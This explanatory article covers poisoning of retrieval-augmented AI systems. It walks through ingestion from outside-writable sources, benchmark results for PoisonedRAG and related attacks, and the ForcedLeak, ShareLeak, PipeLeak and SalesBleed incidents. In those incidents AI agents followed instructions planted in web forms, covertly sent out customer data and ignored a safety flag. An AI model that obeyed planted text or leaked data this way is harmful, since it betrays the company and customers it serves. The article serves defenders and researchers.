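# Which outside data sources can poison a retrieval-augmented AI system, and why teams overlook them

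## How outside text gets into a vector database

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, a program trained to produce text, which uses them to write an answer. The model's training data goes out of date and rarely covers a company's private files, but the lookup lets the model answer from sources such as last week's price list. Customer-support assistants, workplace search tools and search engines that write out an answer often work this way.

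Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a language model to Wikipedia. They split a December 2018 copy into 21 million passages of 100 words, retrieved the few most relevant to each question, and added them to the question before the model answered. They also showed that replacing the stored passages updates what the system knows without retraining the model. This is much of the appeal for a business, but it also creates the security problem, because anyone who supplies new text can influence the answers.

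The text in the first RAG store came from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. But the store was a fixed copy, so vandalism could get in only if it was on the site when the copy was made. Many current systems update their stores continually through ingestion, the automatic process that fetches documents, extracts their text, splits it into pieces and stores them.

### An invented support assistant

Tallowby is an invented company that sells accounting software to small firms. Its support assistant answers questions from customers and staff. Ingestion fills the assistant's store from seven sources:

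- The product manuals hold Tallowby's own instructions for each version of the software.
- The support tickets hold customers' descriptions of their problems and the replies from staff.
- The customer forum holds questions and answers that users post for one another.
- The product reviews hold star ratings and comments from the company's website.
- The shared drive holds price lists, training guides, meeting notes and files exchanged with contractors.
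- The supplier web pages hold documentation for the payment service and other components that the software relies on.
- The partner's API feed (an API is an interface through which one program requests data from another) holds tax codes from a payroll firm, each with a short written description.

The forum posts and reviews are user-generated content, meaning text that members of the public post on a platform.

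### One forum thread, from website to store

Suppose a customer writes on the forum that Tallowby's software rejects a licence key after an upgrade, and a second customer replies with a fix. The thread is about 300 words long.

That night the ingestion job reads the forum through a connector, its link to another system, and collects everything new since the previous run. The thread arrives as a web page full of menus, profile pictures and dates. A loader, the code that turns a file, page or record into plain text, removes the layout and keeps the words. It may or may not keep the provenance, the record of where a text came from and who wrote it.

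Next the job cuts the text into chunks, short passages that it can store and look up separately. At 100 words each, the thread makes three. Chunk size is a compromise. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large chunk can obscure its main point, while a small one can split an idea. A model much smaller than the one that writes the answers then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that usually has hundreds of entries or more. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

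The job writes each embedding to the vector database with the chunk's text. The assistant can then retrieve the thread, possibly before anyone at Tallowby has read it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much delay checking first adds. In its tests, new items became retrievable within 3 milliseconds when the store admitted them provisionally. Clean items took 6.3 seconds when they had to pass an automated check before anyone could retrieve them. A six-second delay would hardly matter for a support assistant, but a check by a person could take days, which is harder to justify.

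### How a question finds its chunks

A customer now asks the assistant, "Why does my licence key fail after the upgrade?" The system turns the question into an embedding too and looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question q and a chunk c,

cosine similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

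Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Chunk | Embedding | Length | q · c | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reply with the fix | (5, 12) | 13 | 15 + 48 = 63 | 63 / 65 = 0.97 |
| Manual page on licence keys | (4, 3) | 5 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Review complaining about the price | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 |
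| Supplier page on card payments | (4, −3) | 5 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 / 25 = 0 |

Top-k retrieval keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. With k = 2, the model receives the forum reply and the manual page, but with k = 1 it receives only the forum reply. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a chunk, so a stranger's text can outrank the company's own manual.

Real systems rank chunks in different ways. Lewis and colleagues ranked by q · c alone, without dividing by the lengths (the order in the table would be the same), and used an approximate search to avoid comparing every question with all 21 million chunks. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also describes sparse retrieval, which matches terms, and hybrids that combine it with vector search. Mu and colleagues describe hybrids as now the mainstream choice, often with a second model, a reranker, that re-sorts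 the best candidates. These refinements can change which chunk ranks highest, but they still rank by relevance, and a false statement about licence keys can be highly relevant to a question about them.

In prompt assembly, the last step before the answer, the system combines the developer's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the customer's question into one piece of text and passes it to the model. According to *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), this step treats all retrieved text alike and does not itself protect against malicious instructions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of such applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which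 text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) represents the store as a set of documents D = {d₁, …, dₙ}. For a question q, the retriever picks a subset D_q of k documents, and the model G produces the answer y = G(q, D_q). An attacker who adds one document to D may change D_q, and through it y, without touching the model, the retriever or the question. The paper therefore places the threat to the store's integrity at the step where the system embeds and stores documents, before retrieval begins.

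### The ingestion attack surface

The ingestion attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can cause text to enter the vector database. Ingestion is one part of a longer path, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and the final response with any clean-up. The survey marks four surfaces where attackers act (S1 to S4) and pairs each with a layer where defenders can act (L1 to L4). It then sorts 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences.

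| Surface | What the attacker does | Attack papers | Matching defence layer | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Plants content before retrieval | 42 | L1: integrity and provenance of the store, and clean-up | 4 |
| S2 | Manipulates the query, the ranking or the retriever | 5 | L2: hardening of retrieval | 12 |
| S3 | Exploits text once it is in the prompt | 1 | L3: isolation of retrieved text and robust answering | 21 |
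| S4 | Extracts private knowledge from the store | 16 | L4: access control and confidentiality | 19 |

About two thirds of the attack papers cover attacks that start with planted content, but only one defence paper in fourteen works at that point. Even that share slightly overstates the work on prevention, because only two of these four defence papers (L1) deal with admission and provenance. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passage that caused it, after the damage is done.

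Only one paper falls under S3, despite the attention prompt injection gets, because Xu, Zhang and colleagues file each paper under the first point at which its attack acts. An attack that plants instructions in the store therefore counts as S1. The figures measure what researchers chose to write about and are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a working system. The exact proportions are also somewhat uncertain, because a language model did the screening and experts then picked 132 papers from 552 eligible ones, but selection alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 42 to 4.

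*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) splits indexing into acquiring documents, preprocessing them and building the index. Only acquisition takes in material from outside the organisation, so an attacker can reach the two later steps only through what acquisition lets in. Document ingestion is also a common entry point in the paper's catalogue, where it accounts for 16 of the 38 attacks, 14 of them poisoning attacks. The share is lower than in the survey partly because the paper treats knowledge graphs, images and conversation memory as separate attack surfaces, whereas the survey counts planted graph and memory content under S1.

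They also class a system's sources as internal, authenticated or open, and put untrusted third-party suppliers in the open class with the public internet. Their rules lower four poisoning risks when the sources are internal, but not when they are authenticated. Giving authenticated sources no reduction seems right wherever anyone can register for an account.

### Write access to the database and write access to a source

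At Tallowby, two engineers and the ingestion job can write to the vector database. An attacker would have to steal a password or break into a server to change its records directly, and companies have long experience guarding against both.

An attacker who can write to a source doesn't need permission to write to the database. Anyone with a forum account can post, for example, and the ingestion job, which does have that permission, copies the post into the database on its next run. *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes attackers getting crafted content into the database either through "cyber access" or by abusing the ingestion mechanism.

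An outside-writable source is any source that someone outside the organisation can get text into. Planted text is text that an attacker puts there so that the system will ingest and retrieve it. *DenialRAG* (2026) gives Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as public examples of sources that the deployer does not fully control. Its private examples are company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties, which suggests that requiring a login may not be enough to keep planted text out of a source.

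The database software may not restrict who can add documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that FAISS, a software library for searching embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding system has to supply those rules. If Tallowby's engineers never wrote any, anything the connectors can read goes into the database.

Threat models in published security research mostly assume that the attacker can get planted text into the system. A threat model is a team's account, written or unstated, of who might attack a system and by what route. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lets its attacker add one document per target question to a corpus that the system later indexes, and treats whether a real deployment would allow this as out of scope. Xu, Zhou and colleagues use a more realistic attacker, who can submit content to the incoming stream or control a source that the organisation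 has already authorised, but cannot alter the store's own records of provenance and visibility.

Such experiments usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test questions for which the attacker gets the intended result. The rate can be high with only a handful of planted texts, but it applies only to attackers who can already get text into the database. Whether a given company's forum or ticket queue allows this depends on that company's connectors, so no benchmark can determine it.

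Attackers need to know which sources feed the assistant, but these are seldom secret. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* describes how attackers can identify them by reading public documentation or by questioning the system and looking for references to its sources. For example, if an assistant's answer links to a forum thread, attackers can tell that it retrieves text from that forum.

### False facts, planted instructions and poisoned training data

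Attackers can use planted text in two ways. In knowledge poisoning, the attacker plants false statements so that the system, which uses retrieved text as evidence, repeats them as fact. A forum post might falsely claim that Tallowby's software keeps its own backups and that customers can delete theirs. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions, which the model follows instead of treating them as evidence. A post might tell the assistant to send customers to a support number that the attacker controls. One document can contain both kinds of text, and MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both in one entry.

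Training-data poisoning happens earlier and outside the vector database, when an attacker tampers with the text a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues describe, for example, attackers buying web domains that appear in a published list of training pages and replacing their content. They classify attacks by what the attacker controls, and they separate control of training data from control of resources, which are the documents and web pages a model reads while in use. This difference matters to Tallowby because its engineers can delete a bad chunk from the store once they find it, whereas a fault acquired in training stays in the model, which another company may have developed.

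Sources name and classify poisoning inconsistently. Mu and colleagues use "data poisoning" for malicious text in a RAG store, while Vassilev and colleagues use it for training data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, issued a new top ten for language-model applications in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the list has separate items for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses. One planted forum post could fall under any of the three. Nouyep and colleagues mapped their catalogue onto the 2025 edition and placed the main risk from corpus poisoning under three of the ten headings.

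Some assistants have no vector database. An agent, meaning a model that can call other software to carry out a task, may open a support ticket or a web page when it needs it. MITRE gives this case its own entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*. Planted text may then reach the model without being chunked or embedded, and it need not be stored until someone asks a question that retrieves it. The risk still depends on the source, because an outsider who can write to the ticket or page can get text to the model.

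## What a planted text must do to change an answer

Getting a false post into Tallowby's store doesn't by itself change what the assistant tells customers. The system must first retrieve the post for the question the attacker has in mind, and the model must then give the attacker's answer instead of the one it would otherwise have given. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Together they give a simple formula:

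P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changed, given retrieved)

Suppose an attacker has posted the false claim about backups on Tallowby's forum. Over a month, 200 customers ask about deleting backups, each in their own words. The system retrieves the post for 120 of them, so P(retrieved) is 0.6. The assistant repeats the false claim to 60 of those 120, so the probability that it repeats the claim after retrieving the post is 0.5. The attack succeeds for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the questions, or 60 customers. Halving either probability would halve the number of customers who receive the false claim, and if either is close to zero, the attack rarely succeeds.

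The formula assumes that the assistant never gives the attacker's answer by accident. Researchers try to exclude accidental matches in different ways. *DenialRAG* uses only questions that the system answers correctly before the attack, while *ToxicRAG* doesn't count an attack as successful if the system gave the false answer without the planted text.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. The generation part is a passage of about 30 words that states the false answer as fact. GPT-4 wrote the passage, and the researchers checked whether a model given only that passage would repeat the false answer. If it didn't, they asked GPT-4 for another. On average, they needed fewer than three passages.

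The retrieval part goes at the start of the planted text. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the target question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can search for words that raise the similarity score. This extra knowledge helped very little, and in the main tests with Google's PaLM 2, using the question alone did at least as well on all three datasets.

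Those datasets were Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, whose stores come from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, whose store comes from web pages. The researchers picked 100 questions at random from each dataset, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five texts for each question. The attack success rate was 97% on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO when PaLM 2 wrote the answers. With seven other models, including GPT-4, the rates were between 88% and 98%.

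Testing the question and the false passage separately showed that a planted text must both be retrieved and lead the system to the false answer. When the planted texts contained only the question, the system retrieved nearly all of them, but the attack succeeded for only 3% of NQ questions. When they contained only the false passage, the system retrieved about half of them on NQ, and the attack succeeded for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone was enough, with 99% of the texts retrieved and a 100% success rate. Someone who posts a clear but wrong answer on a forum may therefore meet both conditions without knowing anything about embeddings.

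The headline rates owe a lot to the number of planted texts. Five planted texts can fill all five places, which leaves the model with nothing else to read. The researchers also measured success when only some of the five retrieved texts were planted:

| Planted texts among the five retrieved | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
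| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first row better represents an attacker who can post only once. It also shows how much a second post helps. Suppose the system retrieves any given post half the time. On the NQ figures, one post succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. If the attacker posts twice and the system retrieves each post independently, it retrieves exactly one with probability 0.5 and both with probability 0.25, so the probability of success rises to 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.43. The system would probably retrieve two similar posts together or not at all, which gives 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, still well above 0.24.

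Retrieving more texts dilutes the planted ones but doesn't remove their effect. When the system retrieved 50 texts, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

The automatic check counted some failed attacks as successes because it looked for the false answer anywhere in the reply. In one such reply, GPT-4 credited John Williams with the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers read the replies, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on NQ fell from 97% to 92%. The attack also failed when a planted text mentioned the correct answer and the model gave that answer instead.

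The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the 1,000 answers changed. A company that tests its assistant on a fixed list of questions would probably not notice the attack unless the list included a targeted question.

### Why the share of the store is a poor measure of risk

Five planted texts are a tiny part of any of these stores. For every million texts in a store, the table shows the number planted to target one question, along with the attack's success rate against PaLM 2. The last row comes from a separate test on a Wikipedia store like the one Lewis and colleagues built.

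| Store | Clean texts | Planted texts per million | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 1.9 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.96 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.57 | 91% |
| All of Wikipedia, with the NQ questions | 21,015,324 | 0.24 | 95% |

Between the first row and the last, the planted share falls to about an eighth, while success falls by two percentage points.

A top-k system retrieves the planted text whenever fewer than k other texts score higher for the question. Adding a million passages about football to Tallowby's store doesn't change that count for a question about backups, because none of them scores well on it. If the store holds 50,000 chunks and 12 of them concern backups, the attacker's post competes with those 12.

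The share of the store that an attacker controls can also overstate their influence. A spammer could fill a tenth of the store with shoe advertisements and have no influence on answers about backups.

The size of the store still matters somewhat, because a larger store is more likely to contain several good passages on any given subject. Subjects the company has barely documented are the most vulnerable. If only two genuine chunks mention an obscure error code and the system retrieves five, a single planted post about that code will almost certainly be among the five.

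A more useful measure is the number of planted texts per question, compared with k and with the number of genuine texts on the same subject. The attacker's work grows with the number of questions, whatever the size of the store. Attacking all 100 NQ questions at once would take 500 texts, still less than 0.02% of the store. Some attacks need fewer texts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe one, UniC-RAG, that groups target questions and uses a small set of texts for all of them. Planting text on public pages that turn up for many questions (see the section on community forums) could also reduce the number needed.

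A forum that supplies only 1% of Tallowby's chunks may supply most of the chunks on a particular fault, so its small overall share is no reason to leave it out of the threat model.

### What a single document can do

An outsider may be able to add only one text, such as a product review. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, which presented the correct answer as out of date. *ToxicRAG* builds on this idea with a story of up to about 220 words. The story says that the old answer used to be accepted, describes made-up events that overturned it, and names authorities that supposedly agree on the new one.

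On four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, ToxicRAG's single document succeeded for 86–91% of NQ questions, 74–80% of HotpotQA questions and 61–63% of MS-MARCO questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 30–46% of NQ questions when limited to one text. The difference probably lies in how the models used the text after retrieval, since a planted text ranked first for 90% of NQ questions under PoisonedRAG and for only 47% under ToxicRAG.

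These results are weak evidence about the retrieval condition because the stores were tiny. The NQ store held 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so almost half of it was poison. The HotpotQA store had 200 clean passages, and the MS-MARCO store had 9,139. The experiment tests the generation condition better, because each store kept the genuine passages relevant to the target questions and the model could often read them alongside the planted ones.

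The MS-MARCO results give a rough estimate of the second factor, the probability that a planted text changes the answer once it is retrieved. The system retrieved at least one planted text for 66% of the questions, and with Llama 3 8B the attack succeeded for 62%. If an attack succeeds only when the system retrieves the text written for that question, the probability was at least 0.62 / 0.66 = 0.94, because the 66% can include questions for which the system retrieved only planted texts meant for other questions.

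The rates are also noisy. Each comes from a single run, and in the paper's retriever comparison, the same model with the default retriever scored 71% on NQ instead of 88%. The margins over rival attacks never exceed 11 points, so they are hard to trust.

Larger and newer models are also vulnerable. *DenialRAG* tested eight models, planting one text per question and retrieving five. On NQ, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded for 33% of questions with GPT-4o, 55% with GPT-5.2 and 46% with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is close to the 48% that Zou and colleagues measured with PaLM 2 when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, although the experiments differ in other ways.

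The wording of the planted text affected success more than the model's age did. Presenting the false answer as an update succeeded for 76% of NQ questions with GPT-5.5. A text phrased more like an instruction reached 92% with GPT-5.2 but 54% with GPT-5.5. DenialRAG's attack names the correct answer and argues that it is wrong, and removing that denial lowered its success rate by 17 percentage points on average. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can't be sure which wording will work best, but several wordings work fairly often.

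### Chunking and reworded questions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Confundo* (2026) that earlier experiments made poisoning look easier than it is. Those experiments often used documents too short to need splitting and the exact question the attacker had expected. In a working system, a chunk boundary may split a planted text, leaving the words that match the question in one chunk and the false answer in the next, so neither chunk meets both conditions.

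They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write planted texts that survive this treatment. Training rewarded the model when its text resembled the target question, led a stand-in model to the false answer, worked for reworded versions of the question, and read naturally. To imitate chunking, the training process cut each text at a random point and scored the better of the two pieces, so the model learned to write texts that still work after losing one end. The texts average about 31 words.

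The tests used questions about Harry Potter, questions about news articles, and a set called OCR-Bench. The system cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and retrieved three. Confundo succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions with one planted text per question and Llama 3 8B writing the answers, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% with other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the attackers had trained only against a much smaller model. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success by 7% and that of the earlier attacks by 40–50%.

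Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time and reported how often the system retrieved the planted text. Dividing the attack's success rate by this retrieval rate gives an estimate of the second factor in the formula.

| Version of Confundo | Retrieved | Success with Llama 3 8B | Success ÷ retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Without training for retrieval | 66% | 61% | 0.92 |
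| Without training for pipeline conditions such as chunking | 91% | 59% | 0.65 |

Without the pipeline training, the system still retrieved nearly all the planted texts, but they changed fewer answers. A fragment can probably lose the false answer and still share enough words with the question to rank well. A test that measures only whether the system retrieves planted texts would miss the difference in how many answers they change.

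The formula fails for another version, which had no training to influence the answer. The system retrieved that version's texts for 5% of questions, but the measured success rate was 6%, so at least some of the successful answers must have matched the attacker's choice by accident.

### Do laboratory attacks work on real systems?

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack on NQ with GPT-4o. It succeeded 88% of the time with a retriever alone, but only 13% of the time after they added chunking and a reranker. A company that uses both might reasonably conclude that its pipeline was safe.

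But success rose to 92% with an attack designed for the fuller pipeline. This attacker needs more skill than a forum user, because the main version of the method relies on open models of the same general type as those in the target system. The attacker doesn't need access to that system. Leaving the reranker out of the optimisation reduced success to 56%, so much of the advantage comes from knowing that a reranker exists.

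Hu and colleagues found that rerankers hindered attacks much less. Adding one lowered Confundo's success rate from 88% to 78%, and the best earlier attack still reached 55%. Chunk length may explain part of the disagreement with Nie and colleagues, who used chunks of 128 to 512 characters. A 128-character chunk holds only about 20 words, too few for a complete PoisonedRAG text.

Chunking is a weak defence for many of the sources that outsiders can write to. A product review or a forum reply is often shorter than one chunk, so the system may store it whole. Hu and colleagues found that the older attacks remain effective on short documents. Chunking hinders an attacker more when they can change only a paragraph in the middle of a long web page.

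In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), hybrid search blocked every attack whose wording was chosen using the retriever's internal calculations. Plain-language attacks are harder to block, because text that repeats the customer's own words also ranks well in a keyword search. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that an attacker who knew two randomly chosen terms from each question could get planted text in front of the model for 39.5% of 162 long questions under hybrid search. That figure measures only retrieval, so the share of changed answers would be lower.

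*MIRAGE* (2025) objects that many attacks assume the attacker knows the user's exact question. Rewording the question reduces success by an amount that depends on the attack and the test. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, rewording lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG also did worse against an agent that chose its own searches, succeeding 72% of the time on NQ and 52% on MS-MARCO. Support questions are probably easier to predict than most, since customers paste in error messages and ask about the same upgrades. Tallowby's attacker could read the forum to see how customers phrase their questions.

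Most experiments also assume a single attacker. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) points to recent benchmarks in which several attackers compete, and success rates measured with one attacker can mislead in that setting. This matters much more for a question such as which accounting software to buy, where rival sellers might all plant text, than for a question about one company's licence keys.

The benchmarks may understate the danger to company assistants, because most of their questions are about public facts that a model may already know. A system can have the model compare retrieved texts with its own knowledge, and *PURPOSE* (2026) found that earlier attacks rarely succeeded for more than 20% of questions against one such system, although its own attack did better. But in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without documents, and outdated documents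 still overrode its answer in 74 of 83 medical cases, 12 of 46 legal cases and 2 of 18 programming cases. The effect therefore varies widely, and the results from the smaller samples are uncertain. The model has no knowledge of its own about how Tallowby's licence keys behave after last week's upgrade, so it has nothing to compare with the forum post.

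## Web forms, support tickets and saved conversations

Almost anyone can create a support ticket at Tallowby, even though outsiders can't read them. The contact form on the company's website has fields for a name, an email address and a description of the problem, and submitting it opens a ticket. The sender doesn't have to be a customer or give a real name. The ticket goes into the same internal system where staff keep their own notes. After the next ingestion run, the assistant can retrieve the stranger's words as company data.

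Any free-text field, where people can type whatever they like, lets them add text to an assistant's data if its records feed the assistant. A drop-down menu doesn't, as long as the server rejects answers that aren't on the menu. Forms with free-text fields include sales-lead forms, which create records of possible customers, and feedback forms, which attach comments to an order or a ticket. Public product reviews, covered in the next section, are also free text, but other customers can see them and object, whereas a ticket has few readers, who are often in a hurry.

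Suppose someone writes that a Tallowby engineer told them by phone that the software keeps its own backups, and then asks how to change an invoice address. A support worker explains how to change the address and closes the ticket. The store now holds the false claim along with a staff reply that doesn't contradict it.

The best-documented attacks through forms and tickets plant instructions rather than false facts, and they target agents that read records live, without a vector database. The planted text is easy to get retrieved in these cases, because the agent opens a sales lead when an employee asks about it. A chunk planted in a vector database, by contrast, can be retrieved for many people and many questions for as long as it stays there. The live cases are good evidence that strangers' text reaches models inside companies and that the models sometimes follow instructions in it, but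 weak evidence of how often a vector search would retrieve that text.

### ForcedLeak

Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep records of their customers and sales, and its Agentforce platform to build agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets people outside a company, such as website visitors or conference attendees, fill in a form that creates a record of a possible customer, called a lead. In July 2025 the security company Noma found a way to steal CRM data through this form and named the attack ForcedLeak.

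Noma first looked for a suitable field. Its report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak* on a security forum, gives the limits as 40 characters each for the first name and the company, 80 each for the last name and the email address, and 42,000 for the description. The description can therefore hold about 7,000 words, far more than a set of instructions needs.

A shorter limit would offer limited protection, because a false passage of about 30 words can be enough to change an answer, and even a 500-character box could hold one. At Tallowby's chunk size of 100 words, a single submission through the long field could fill 70 chunks, each with a different false claim.

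Noma's attack had four steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description. They ask for the email addresses of the company's leads and for an image whose web address contains those email addresses.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to check the lead by name, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results.
3. The agent opens the record, treats the planted instructions as part of the task and looks up the other leads.
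4. The agent includes the image in its reply. Loading the image sends a request, with the email addresses in it, to the attacker's server.

Noma wrote the employee's request itself and described the wording as "optimized". In it, the employee asked the agent to answer the lead's questions, so instructions that looked like questions could pass as part of the job. The request is realistic because replying to leads is ordinary sales work, but Noma gave no success rate for this or any other wording.

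The last step should have failed because Salesforce allowed images to load only from a list of approved domains. But one Salesforce-related domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma wrote that it could not have gotten the data out without finding this domain, although later attacks on the same form got data out in other ways.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the expired domain. Martin (2025) reported in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* that the company also began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce on 8 September. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

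In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the fix as protection against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". Text from the form still reached the agent, and any instructions that attackers had already planted stayed in the records, which is presumably why Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries.

The agent read the lead live from the CRM system. Noma described what could happen if someone exploited the flaw, but it reported no victims.

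### ShareLeak

In November 2025 another security company, Capsule, found a similar weakness in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Capsule published the details on 15 April 2026 under the name ShareLeak. The attacker typed into the comments box of a form on SharePoint, a Microsoft system companies use to share files and lists.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio joined the comment to the agent's instructions without filtering it, so the model treated a comment disguised as a system message as genuine. The agent then looked up customer data in the connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook.

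In Capsule's tests, a safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still emailed the data out. Data-loss prevention, which is meant to stop confidential data from leaving a company, wasn't triggered because the agent sent the email through an approved Outlook action.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. It rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and assigned the flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-21520. Capsule called the assignment "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the change on its own systems, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

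News reports disagree about whether the patch worked. Claw Times wrote that it did not fully prevent data from leaving, and VentureBeat's headline suggests the same. But the VentureBeat article itself reports only that data left during Capsule's tests despite the safety warning. It describes no successful attack after 15 January, so the evidence that the patch failed is weak.

Sources also conflict on whether the flaws have been used in real attacks. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classes them as "exploited in practice". An AI system wrote the explanation for that classification. It names no victim, and the system may have mistaken Capsule's tests for attacks. In the official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability*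 (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation on 24 January. That is better evidence, but CISA made its assessment almost three months before Capsule published the details, so it can't rule out later attacks.

As with ForcedLeak, no vector database was involved. The form submission went directly into the agent's prompt.

### Three ways out of one Salesforce form

By September 2026, researchers had stolen data through Salesforce's lead form in three different ways:

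| Attack | Published | How the data left | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | A request for an image on an expired domain | Took back the domain and enforced a list of trusted web addresses |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | An email from the agent | Turned on human confirmation by default for email actions |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | Lookups of domain names | Closed the gap in its web-address checks |

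Capsule published PipeLeak alongside ShareLeak. An attacker could submit the form without logging in, and the instructions planted in it took effect when an employee asked the agent to review the lead. The agent then collected other leads and emailed them out. Capsule found no limit on the number of records the agent could send, and the employee saw no sign that it had sent any. According to Capsule, the ForcedLeak fix didn't stop PipeLeak because the fix checked web addresses and PipeLeak used email.

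Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the method of extracting data "configuration-specific", because customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected that an agent is "not really an agent" if a person must approve every operation.

Paz's objection is reasonable if people must approve everything, but approving only emails is a much smaller burden. Salesforce's reply was also incomplete, because an optional safeguard protects only the customers who turn it on. Claw Times reported that Salesforce later "remediated the specific scenario described" and made confirmation the default for email actions.

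In August 2025, before it published the ForcedLeak fix, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that it was adding human confirmation to a series of Agentforce actions to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The ten actions listed include resetting a password and cancelling an order, but not sending an email.

Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, found SalesBleed and reported it in June 2026. The planted text took effect when an agent processed the lead during routine work, without a click from anyone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. The attack sent the data out through the domain name system, which computers use to find the server behind a web address. Looking up a name sends that name across the internet, so stolen data can travel inside it. This bypassed the trusted-address checks Salesforce had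 added after ForcedLeak. Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

Each fix blocked one route by which data could leave, but the form still delivered strangers' text to the agent. Blocking these routes helps prevent data theft but does nothing against knowledge poisoning, which can cause harm without any data leaving the company. For example, a planted ticket could lead Tallowby's assistant to tell customers that they can delete their backups.

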